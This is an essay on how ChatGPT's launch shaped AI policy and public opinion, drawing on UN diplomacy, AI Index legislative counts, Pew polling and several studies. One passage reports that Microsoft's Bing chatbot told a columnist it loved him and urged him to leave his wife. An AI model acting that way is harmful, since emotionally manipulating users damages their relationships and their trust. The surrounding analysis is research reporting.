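In November 2026, a few weeks before the end of his term, Guterres was still calling for international action on AI. At an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he set a target of one year. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). In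 September, a candidate to succeed him had called for regulating AI much like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

### Would a disaster have made the difference?

One explanation for why no international AI agency was created is that AI had not yet caused a catastrophe. Arthur Compton made a version of this argument in 1945, when he doubted that a harmless atomic explosion could persuade countries to make sacrifices for their security.

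Events in 1946 count against the idea that a public demonstration of a dangerous technology leads countries to agree on international control. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was widely known by then. In June the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, with the details of control settled later. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the talks continued for years without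 result.

The two governments agreed that the bomb was terrible but disagreed about who should take the first risk, which is the problem of mutual trust that the Franck committee had identified. So a disaster is not enough to produce international control, though it may help. In Barbados, Guterres made a more urgent appeal than in 2023, citing recent cyberattacks and AI systems behaving in ways their developers had not always anticipated. Governments had still not begun negotiating the framework he wanted.

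### Rivalry, and the problem of checking

Rivalry between the United States and China explains more. At the Council meeting in 2023, China supported a central role for the UN in setting principles for AI, while the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people (Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023)). American opposition to a UN role later hardened, and in September 2025 a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. The leading developers are American, so an agency that the United States refuses to join could not inspect their models. China has given up little by its position so far, because endorsing UN principles is a much smaller concession than admitting foreign inspectors to its companies.

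Even willing governments would find compliance hard to check. Guterres told the Council that powerful models were already widely available, that people could move AI tools around the world "leaving very little trace", and that private companies had an unusually large role. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, said an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). This objection applies more strongly to models that anyone can copy than to training the largest new models, which is what OpenAI proposed to regulate.

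Rivalry cannot explain why the G7 countries, which are allies and trade freely with each other, also settled for a voluntary code.

### Commercial value and disagreement about harm

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI was already a consumer product when diplomats discussed it. Tens of millions of people had used ChatGPT and could see what it was good for, so any limit had obvious drawbacks. France, Germany and China had all worried about those drawbacks when they wrote their own rules.

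The same attraction turned much of the discussion at the UN towards access. EJIL: Talk! found that governments at the Geneva dialogue agreed on little, but that universal access to AI was a recurring theme that could lead to commitments. In Barbados, participants called for regional pools of the chips that run AI models. Countries with little AI mostly want more of it, which an agency set up mainly to restrict the technology would not give them.

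There was also no agreement on what an agency should prevent. OpenAI wanted it to focus on existential risk and let countries decide what an AI may say. Guterres, when he first backed the idea, said that future catastrophes must not distract from the hatred and lies already spreading online. Security Council members talked about autonomous weapons, disinformation and unequal access to the internet. In Geneva, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Nuclear inspectors look for a few materials that instruments can measure, but Clark had told the Council that no standards existed for testing AI systems for misuse or safety, so an AI inspector in 2023 would not have known what counted as a violation.

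American refusal is probably the biggest obstacle to an international AI agency now, since it would block one even if every other country agreed. In 2023 the idea failed at an earlier stage, because no government drafted a treaty. The commercial appeal of AI and confusion over its dangers largely explain why.

The IAEA was created eleven years after Baruch's plan, under a narrower bargain. Countries got help with civilian nuclear technology and in return accepted checks that they were not using it for weapons. Some leaders in Barbados suggested using access to AI in a similar way, but with conditions on the seller. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted companies to accept security principles before entering a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that any country buying access to a model should be able to cut it off in an emergency. A small country has little chance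 of imposing such terms unless it joins a large group of buyers, which might succeed.

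## How much of the 2023 surge the launch caused

Legislators in 80 countries mentioned AI 2,175 times in 2023, up 74% from 1,247 in 2022. These counts come from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report for which researchers search parliamentary records for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Over the same period, the number of AI bills proposed in the US Congress rose from 88 to 181.

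The surge began within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The compilers write that the increase in bills "likely reflects" policymakers' response to the growing abilities and public awareness of technologies such as ChatGPT, but they do not test the idea. Other factors could account for part of the rise. Interest in AI had been growing before the launch, several other events alarmed governments in the spring of 2023, and other companies had their own chatbots.

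### Talk and rules

Congress heard from 131 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2023, up from 18 in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It passed nine AI bills in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), but only one in 2023.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 |
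| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI bills passed by Congress | 9 | 1 |
| AI laws passed in 128 countries | 39 | 28 |
| AI regulations from US federal agencies | 16 | 25 |

The launch may have affected legislation even though the number of new laws fell worldwide, because many of the laws that passed in 2023 must have been in preparation before ChatGPT appeared. The count is also crude because it includes any law that contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Of the 28 laws counted for 2023, only two were mainly about AI, and eight mentioned it in passing.

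Binding rules multiplied later, mostly outside national legislatures. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) shows that American states passed 49 AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, while federal agencies issued 25 AI regulations in the first year and 59 in the second. National laws recovered from 30 to 40, still below the record set in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month.

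The witness figures are also relevant to the complaint that companies dominated the debate in Congress. Companies supplied 27% of the witnesses in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, almost exactly their share in the previous one. Their share rose to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025. The figures don't include private meetings, such as Sam Altman's dinner at the Capitol.

The AI Index's figures for 2023 differ between editions. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition gives 1,557 legislative mentions of AI for that year, instead of the 2,175 in an earlier edition. By then the compilers were counting each legislative session once, however often AI came up, and covering 75 countries and territories instead of 80. The 2025 edition also lists 171 federal bills instead of 181, and 30 national laws instead of 28, even though its count of laws comes from a smaller sample of countries.

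The editions therefore can't be joined into one series. Comparing the old figure for 2022 with the new one for 2023 would give a rise of 25% instead of 74%. Comparing the old figure for 2023 with the new one for 2024 (1,889) would show a fall, though mentions rose by 21% that year.

Attention to AI did not fade after 2023, although attention often fades after a focusing event. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. The share that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The search terms were deliberately broad and included automation, so the true shares are probably lower, but the broad terms would not easily explain the increase.

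The speeches begin in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so we can't use them to tell whether attention jumped at the launch. But the launch is unlikely to be the only cause of the interest that followed, because parliaments talked more about AI in 2026 than in 2023, and a single event in November 2022 would not by itself explain that increase. Newer models and their spread into workplaces probably mattered more by then. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18% to 34%.

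More talk about AI did not necessarily mean more demand for controls. Chueri and Törnberg also sorted the responses that politicians proposed when they discussed AI and work, and found that 55% encouraged adoption and investment, while 22% favored regulation or restriction. Members of governing parties were more likely than the opposition to describe AI as an opportunity. Many politicians who paid attention to AI wanted more of it, whereas the Franck committee had assumed that governments which understood the bomb would want to control it.

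### Growth before ChatGPT

Some of the increase in 2023 would probably have happened without the launch. Mentions of AI in legislatures grew almost 6.5 times between 2016 and 2022, according to Stanford HAI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded more mentions in the US Congress and the British Parliament in 2020, though not in Canada's. Governments published more national AI strategies in 2019 than in any other year up to 2023.

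The year 2022 also makes a low starting point. Mentions had dropped from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022, in the edition published before the launch could affect the figures much, and federal bills had dropped from 134 to 88. Measured against 2021, the rise in 2023 shrinks to about 41% for mentions and 35% for bills. (The figures for mentions come from two editions, but these used similar methods and almost the same number of countries.)

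For bills, 2021 is the fairer comparison because, like 2023, it was the first year of a two-year Congress. Members tend to introduce more bills in the first year, when they also bring back ones that lapsed at the end of the previous Congress. These reintroduced bills can inflate the count. In a January 2023 speech, for example, Jake Auchincloss used ChatGPT to promote a bill he had introduced before.

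By a rough calculation, between about half and all of the rise was unusual. Growth of 6.5 times in six years averages about 37% a year. If mentions had grown at that rate from 2022, they would have reached about 1,700 in 2023, about 470 short of the actual number, which is about half of the increase. If they had stayed at their 2022 level, the whole increase would be unusual. The first assumption probably overstates how much the old trend would have added, because mentions had just fallen.

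The hearings are harder to explain by an existing trend. The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, then grew sevenfold in 2023. Something in late 2022 or early 2023 made Congress want to hear about AI, but ChatGPT's release was not the only possible cause.

### Other events of early 2023

The dates of particular events are more helpful than yearly totals, which can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 from that of an open letter published the following March.

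| Event | Date | Did it depend on ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups with large donors | Active well before 2022 | No, though ChatGPT gave them a much larger audience |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | 7 February 2023 | Partly |
| GPT-4 | 14 March | Hardly at all |
| Letter calling for a six-month pause | 22 March | Partly, through the commercial race |
| Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google | 1 May | Partly, through the commercial race |
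| Statement on the risk of extinction | 30 May | For its audience more than its content |

Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist during a long conversation in February that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, behavior the public had mostly not seen from ChatGPT. Microsoft soon restricted the length of conversations. The company had been testing chatbots in Bing before ChatGPT came out and already had access to OpenAI's newer model, so it might well have released one in 2023 even without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's success gave it a strong reason to hurry. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that Microsoft's adoption of the technology in turn brought ChatGPT more legitimacy and attention.

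Of these events, the release of GPT-4 depended least on ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 months before releasing ChatGPT, and would have released it in 2023 even if ChatGPT had failed. GPT-4 was also more impressive, with OpenAI reporting that it scored around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. Both the pause letter and the White House commitments used GPT-4 as their benchmark.

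The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which had been organising open letters about AI since 2015. Its first letter, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed, asked for research on making AI safe and beneficial, but didn't lead to hearings like those of 2023. By the time of the pause letter, the arguments had become more urgent, but the audience had changed at least as much, since many legislators had used a chatbot or seen somebody use one.

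The letter also provoked an argument about which risks mattered. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a wave of media attention to human extinction after the letter appeared. It also describes a reply from the DAIR Institute, a research group led by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which wanted to focus on harms that AI was already causing. Both sides were addressing a public that ChatGPT had made interested in AI.

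Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also worried that Google, which he had considered a careful steward of the technology, was now racing to match Microsoft. That concern depended on ChatGPT's launch, which had intensified the race.

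**The extinction statement** was a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, signed by Hinton, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. ChatGPT had little influence on its content, since researchers had been writing about the risk of extinction for years. But the statement made front-page news partly because Altman had just become famous for a product that readers had tried.

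Advocacy groups had been preparing for longer. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $55 million in 2019 to start a centre for AI policy research at Georgetown University. It also supported the Center for AI Safety and a fellowship programme that placed technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said this money tilted the debate towards hypothetical catastrophes.

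The groups' influence can't explain why attention rose so suddenly, because their funding and arguments were already in place, but it helps explain what legislators discussed once they were paying attention. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that advocates often develop solutions in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. Licences for advanced models and thresholds based on computing power were solutions of this kind, and using ChatGPT would not have led anyone to a specific threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

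The order of events rules out some explanations. Auchincloss's speech and Ted Lieu's resolution, both in January, came before everything in the table except the advocacy groups, so they are the clearest political effects of ChatGPT alone, though both were mostly symbolic. The Senate hearing of 16 May can't have been a response to the extinction statement, which came out two weeks later, but it followed all the other events.

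In Brussels, Dragoș Tudorache changed his mind about generative AI between February and April 2023, the same months in which GPT-4 and the pause letter came out. ChatGPT was probably necessary for this change but was not enough on its own.

### Who led the debate in Sweden

A Swedish study helps show how attention spread from a product to politics. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, read them all, and kept the 74 that were actually about AI. Three native speakers with doctorates summarised each piece and recorded whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk.

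The number of pieces rose noticeably from January 2023. Most of the growth was in pieces about short-term risks, such as bias in police software, while pieces about long-term risks, such as human extinction, increased more modestly. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, people from industry 15 and politicians 14. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces on it.

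Academics led the debate and politicians were relatively quiet, according to the paper. In the 1980s and 1990s, by contrast, earlier research found that Swedish voters tended to follow the parties in their opinions about computers and robots. If academics also led the debate elsewhere in 2023, the launch affected policy largely by giving experts a larger audience, and politicians responded to the experts as well as to ChatGPT. Similarly, in London, warnings from AI developers seem to have moved Rishi Sunak towards a focus on AI safety.

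The study is too small to support much more than that. Opinion pages reflect what editors choose to print, and professors may write more opinion pieces than ministers do. Sweden's government also had less reason than most to lead, because the important decisions about AI law were being made in Brussels. Politicians in Washington, by contrast, were vocal.

### If OpenAI had waited

If OpenAI had shelved its chatbot for good in autumn 2022, as it nearly did, the technology would not have stayed obscure for long. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022, and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA, which made headlines that June when one of its engineers claimed it was sentient.

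Without ChatGPT, Anthropic might not have taken OpenAI's place. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, mainly to businesses and developers, and didn't open a website for the general public until July. It had held Claude back partly to avoid speeding up competition, and it might have waited longer if it hadn't had ChatGPT to compete with.

Making a chatbot public was also not enough by itself. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans on a free website in August 2022. It was briefly known for insulting Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but Congress took little notice. To have the same effect as ChatGPT, another product would have had to be easy to use and good enough that people wanted to show it to colleagues.

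The most likely substitute for ChatGPT was therefore GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. It was ready, it was better than anything the public had used, and OpenAI had intended ChatGPT partly as practice for releasing it. On this account, ChatGPT's launch brought the public demonstration forward by about three and a half months. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to programmers, as it had offered GPT-3, the demonstration might not have come until Google or Microsoft released a good public chatbot, perhaps later in 2023.

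A delay of a few months would have mattered more in some places than in others:

- **Congress** passed no general AI law in the following three years, so a later start to its hearings would probably have made little difference to the result.
- **The European Parliament** adopted its position in June 2023. A demonstration in the middle of March would have left it three months to rewrite the text. One in the summer would have come too late, and Parliament might have entered the final negotiations without a firm position on general-purpose models.
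- **The Bletchley summit** may have been the most sensitive to timing. Matt Clifford doubted that China would have agreed six months later, and Sunak lost office in July 2024.

A later demonstration could also have been stronger. Without ChatGPT, officials' first chatbot would have been GPT-4, a larger jump from what they knew. That might have alarmed them more, and it might equally have led to hastier rules, the danger that OpenAI's policy of gradual release was supposed to reduce.

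### What comparisons over time can show

ChatGPT reached most rich countries at once, so no comparable group of legislatures was left unexposed. Even China, where OpenAI did not offer the service, was exposed to it through the news and domestic rivals.

Comparisons of 2022 with 2023 can show that attention rose, roughly by how much, and that it rose faster than the recent trend, but they can't show how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the open letters. Surveys that happened to be conducted before and after the launch, such as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), have the same weakness. Monthly counts would help isolate the earliest effects, since of these causes only ChatGPT could explain a jump in December or January, but by April their effects overlapped.

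Most of the evidence about causes comes from changes to draft laws and from people's explanations of their decisions. The changes are dated, but the reasons for them are seldom stated, and officials recalling what influenced them tend to favor a good story over an accurate one. The evidence is most convincing where the two sources agree, as they do for the EU's AI Act.

### A verdict for each policy

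The grades below compare what happened with what would probably have happened by the end of 2023 if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. "Decisive" means the measure would not have existed, "strong" means it would have been much weaker or later, "moderate" means the launch was one of several important causes, and "weak" means the result would have been about the same.

| Policy response | Effect of the launch | Main reasons |
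|---|---|---|
| Italy's block of ChatGPT | Decisive | The order concerned this product and followed its data leak |
| Hearings and bills in Congress | Strong | Witnesses increased sevenfold and senators cited ChatGPT; part of the rise in bills was due to the legislative calendar |
| Laws passed by Congress | Weak | Congress passed one AI bill in 2023 and no general AI law afterwards |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Strong | The Council had left the details for later; Parliament filled them in after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter |
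| White House commitments and executive order | Moderate | ChatGPT added urgency; earlier programmes, voice cloning and concern about future models shaped the content |
| Bletchley summit | Moderate | Developers' warnings and GPT-4 mattered as much; ChatGPT supplied the public interest |
| China's rules on generative AI | Strong on timing, weak on aims | Chinese companies rushed to build similar products; the priority of controlling information was older |
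| Calls for an international agency | Moderate | ChatGPT made OpenAI and the subject prominent; the proposals were about much more capable systems |

The EU's "strong" grade is the firmest of the three, because the Council's text from December 2022 shows what the law looked like just before ChatGPT could influence it. No such document exists for the White House or the Bletchley summit. Biden's staff might have produced a similar order in response to GPT-4 alone, and Sunak might have wanted a summit as soon as the heads of the leading laboratories told him they were worried. The hardest part of the question is whether the laboratory heads would have gained his attention without a famous product.

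## Who had used ChatGPT, and how opinion moved

In March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, 14% of American adults had used it and 42% had never heard of it. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), which surveyed 10,701 people. Pew, an American polling organisation, recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its results should be close to those for the whole adult population. TechSpot remarked that the amount of news coverage might suggest much wider use.

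For most Americans, then, the demonstration was second-hand during the months when governments were working out their first responses.

### Use during 2023

About eight in ten people with a postgraduate degree had heard of ChatGPT by March, compared with 41% of those with a high school education or less. Among people who had tried it, 35% called it extremely or very useful, 39% somewhat useful, and 27% not very or not at all useful.

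By July, 18% of adults had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT*, about 4 percentage points more than in March. Part of this increase may come from a change in the questions. In March Pew counted people who had used the chatbot for entertainment, learning or work, while in July it also counted anyone who said they had ever used it. The July users made up 24% of the people who had heard of ChatGPT, which implies that about three quarters of adults had heard of it, roughly 17 percentage points more than in March.

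Use of ChatGPT varied most by age. Among people who had heard of it, about four in ten adults under 30 had used it by July, compared with 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 5% of those aged 65 or over. Many congressional staff are young graduates and many senators are over 65, so the staff who drafted a senator's questions about ChatGPT had probably used it more than the senator had.

Eighteen percent of American adults is more than 40 million people, but they were a minority, so any change in national opinion that year had to involve many people who had never used ChatGPT.

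### The rise in concern

Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023, according to *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. The share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%, and the share who felt both equally fell from 46% to 36%.

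The December survey ran from 12 to 18 December (Pew Research Center, 2026), about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, though it is often treated as a measure of opinion before the launch. ChatGPT already had over a million users, yet concern was only one point higher than in November 2021. The launch had hardly moved national opinion by then. The rise came at some point in the following seven and a half months, which also included the release of GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. With only two surveys, nobody can tell which of those months mattered most.

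Older Americans provide the best evidence that hands-on experience was not the main cause of the rise in concern. Between the two surveys, concern among people aged 65 or over rose from 45% to 61% (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*), but no more than about 5% of that age group had used ChatGPT. Even if all of them had become concerned after trying it, they would account for only about 5 points of the 16-point rise. The other 11 or so must have come from people who had not used it. Sampling error could change these numbers by a few points but would not reverse the conclusion.

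These people must have got their impression of AI elsewhere, such as from the news, relatives who had tried a chatbot, or another AI product. News coverage must therefore explain a good part of the shift, though Pew's figures can't show how much. Coverage in 2023 included warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of AI companies, which people would not have come across by using ChatGPT for everyday tasks.

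The concern was also fairly general. When Pew asked in August 2023 about eight specific uses of AI, 35% to 49% of people were unsure what effect it was having, depending on the use. While 49% thought AI helped shoppers find products online, 15% thought it hurt. On privacy, 53% thought it did more harm than good, and 10% thought the opposite.

In July 2023, two thirds of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate chatbots than that it would go too far. Among Democrats, 75% held this view, as did 59% of Republicans, counting independents with the party they leaned towards. Congress would not have faced much public opposition to a chatbot law that summer, although poll answers on a new subject can change once people hear the drawbacks of a particular law.

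Opinion moved in a similar direction in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares representative surveys of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 people in July and August 2023. Respondents considered seven situations in which AI might help make a decision. Acceptance fell significantly in four, and demand for human oversight grew. The first survey preceded ChatGPT's release, but the second came about a year and a half later, long enough for many other things to affect opinion.

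### Late joiners on Twitter

Discussion of ChatGPT on Twitter became more critical within about two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected about 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million people between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. They used GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, to sort the tweets by attitude to ChatGPT, and its labels matched a researcher's on 87% of a sample of 500. Over the whole period, 51% of the tweets were neutral, 31% positive and about 18% negative.

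The researchers then used people's profiles to work out their jobs and countries. People whose jobs required programming skills tended to join the discussion early, and those whose jobs required mathematics were more positive than others. People in jobs that depended on writing joined later and were less positive. On 10 December, for example, one user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Many writers, editors and art directors responded with criticism about ethics and the devaluing of creative work.

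People who started tweeting about ChatGPT later in the period were, on average, less positive about it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that average opinion became less positive mainly because sceptics joined the discussion, while the early enthusiasts mostly kept their opinions.

Suppose 100 people, most of them programmers, tweet about ChatGPT in the first week, and 60 of them like it. A month later none of them has changed their mind, but another 100 people, most of them writers, have started tweeting about it, and only 20 of the newcomers like it.

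| | First week | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Early users who like ChatGPT | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Newcomers who like ChatGPT | None have joined yet | 20 of 100 |
| Everyone who likes ChatGPT | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Approval has dropped by 20 points although nobody has changed their mind. The overall percentages would be the same if no one had joined and 20 of the original 100 had turned against ChatGPT. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know who is speaking in each period.

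The Twitter data are good evidence that sceptics joined late, but weaker evidence that early users kept their opinions. The researchers compared early and late joiners using one average score per person and did not track how each person's tweets changed from week to week, so some early enthusiasts may also have cooled. They could identify the jobs of fewer than a third of the users, and they describe their results as associations, not proof of cause. Twitter users also include a larger share of programmers and a smaller share of manual workers than the general public.

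An earlier study, *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), likewise found that interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release but overall sentiment did not change significantly. Both studies suggest that the launch brought more people into the conversation about AI without quickly changing the minds of those already in it. An official who judged the public mood from Twitter in early December would have heard disproportionately from people with technical jobs.

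#### Did the same thing happen in the polls?

A composition effect of this kind can't explain the national rise in Pew's figures. Pew surveys a sample of all adults, including people who don't want to discuss AI, and weights the answers to match the population. Sceptics were therefore in the sample from the start rather than joining late.

Changes in opinion within Pew's smaller groups are harder to interpret, because people can move between groups. Concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, but that group also grew from 26% to 33% of adults. Perhaps the original members kept their views and the newcomers were worried.

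Newcomers to the group probably don't explain the whole rise to 47%. If nobody had left the group, its original members would have been 26 of every 33 people in it by August. If their views had not changed, about 8 of those 26 would have been more concerned than excited. Even if all 7 newcomers were also more concerned than excited, which is very unlikely, the total would be about 15 of 33, or 46%. Some of the people who already knew a lot about AI must therefore have become more worried in 2023.

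The two results cover different periods, so they don't conflict. The Twitter data end on 1 February 2023, before GPT-4 and the open letters. Early users could have stayed enthusiastic over the winter and become worried in the spring.

### Local officials before and after the launch

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Sophia Hatz and three colleagues surveyed 524 local US policymakers in 2022 and 504 in 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release.

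| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for regulating AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Support for regulating AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Negative view of AI's long-term effect | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation among Republicans grew by 25 points, which cut the gap between them and officials as a whole from 13 points to 6. Most Republicans in local office seem to have wanted some regulation in the first half of 2023, though Republican leaders in Washington later argued that it would hold America back.

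These increases are too large to be flukes of sampling. With about 500 people in each survey, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about six points for the whole group. (The margin for Republicans is wider because there were fewer of them.)

The paper dates the first survey to April to May 2022 in its summary, but to May to June in the description of its methods. Either way, the survey took place at least five months before ChatGPT's release. Unlike Pew's December survey, it therefore provides a baseline for a before-and-after comparison that the launch could not have affected.

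The sampling matters more. Hatz and her colleagues drew a new random sample for each survey instead of questioning the same officials again, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind. Here too, the mix of respondents may have changed. By 2023 AI was in the news every day, and officials who were worried about it may have been more willing to answer questions on it. This could have inflated the increases, though only a very large difference in willingness would produce all of an 18-point rise.

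Some officials also read a prompt before the question about AI's long-term effect, which could have influenced their answers, but the researchers found no significant difference.

Officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with benefits for innovation and infrastructure. The researchers' main statistical analysis found no significant change between 2022 and 2023 in the specific effects officials expected, even though officials had become much more supportive of regulation and more pessimistic about the long term.

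One possible reason is that ChatGPT and the news about it convinced officials that AI was arriving sooner than they had thought. That would have made existing worries more urgent without adding new ones. Arati Prabhakar said the demonstration in the Oval Office had a similar effect on President Biden. The survey can't confirm this explanation, but it is consistent with the number of officials who said they felt underprepared.

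The researchers say they can't rule out other influences over the same period. Still, the survey comes closer than any poll of the general public to testing the Franck committee's hope that people in government would want controls. Most local officials wanted them, although they had little power over the companies developing AI.

### Wider use and steady concern, 2023 to 2026

After 2023, use of ChatGPT kept growing, while concern about AI stayed roughly the same. The figures for use in this table come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), and those for opinion come from McClain and Park.

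| Year | Used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Before its release | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | Not asked | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 9% |

In 2026, Pew changed its question about ChatGPT use and also began asking about other chatbots, so the last increase is approximate, but the overall direction is clear. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* reports that a fifth of American adults had still heard nothing about ChatGPT in early 2025.

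By February 2026, about half of American adults used a chatbot, and about a quarter used one daily. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Two thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Worldwide, ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn.

Americans both use AI more and worry about it more than they did in 2022, but the two increases happened at different times. Concern jumped while fewer than one in five adults had used ChatGPT, then stayed almost level as that share more than doubled. If using AI were the main cause of concern, concern should have kept rising after 2023.

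The steady total does hide changes within age groups:

| Age | More concerned, 2022 | More concerned, 2023 | More concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30 to 49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 or over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

The idea that use leads to concern fits adults under 30 but not people aged 50 to 64. Most adults under 30 had used ChatGPT by early 2025, and they have become steadily more worried since 2024. More people aged 50 to 64 were using ChatGPT in 2026 than in 2023, but their concern fell by 12 points. The oldest group has used ChatGPT much less than young adults and is still the most concerned.

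Concern about jobs may explain more of the difference. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it rose only from 69% to 72%. Someone starting a career has more reason to worry about this than someone near retirement. But using chatbots could still play a part, because young workers may first realise that a chatbot can do their work when they try it.

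People also seem to judge how useful chatbots are to them separately from AI's effect on society. In February 2026, 30% of all adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% of adults said that chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

Americans are unusually worried, too. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults surveyed were more concerned than excited. The share was around half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. People who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be concerned, though one would expect the opposite if contact with new technology were the main source of worry. They also tended to be older and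 less educated, so their internet habits may not be the reason.

National totals don't show whether the people who use chatbots are the same people who worry about AI. In 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. Those figures would be possible whether nearly all users were worried or almost none were. Even a close overlap wouldn't show whether the use or the worry came first, since worried people may avoid chatbots or may try them to learn what the concern is about.

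## Whether trying AI persuades better than being shown evidence

Researchers can test whether using a chatbot makes people more or less worried about AI by giving one to some people at random and withholding it from others. Polls can't settle the question, because people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Researchers have run several such experiments since January 2023, and others that test the effect of headlines and warnings.

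Whether trying AI persuades better than being shown evidence depends on the person and the claim. A lawyer, a senator and a retired voter can check different things. "AI can write a good letter", "AI companies should need a licence" and "a future AI system could kill millions of people" are also separate claims. An evening with ChatGPT might settle the first but give the user almost no evidence about the third.

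### How much a test should change a belief

Under Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, the effect a piece of evidence should have on a belief depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

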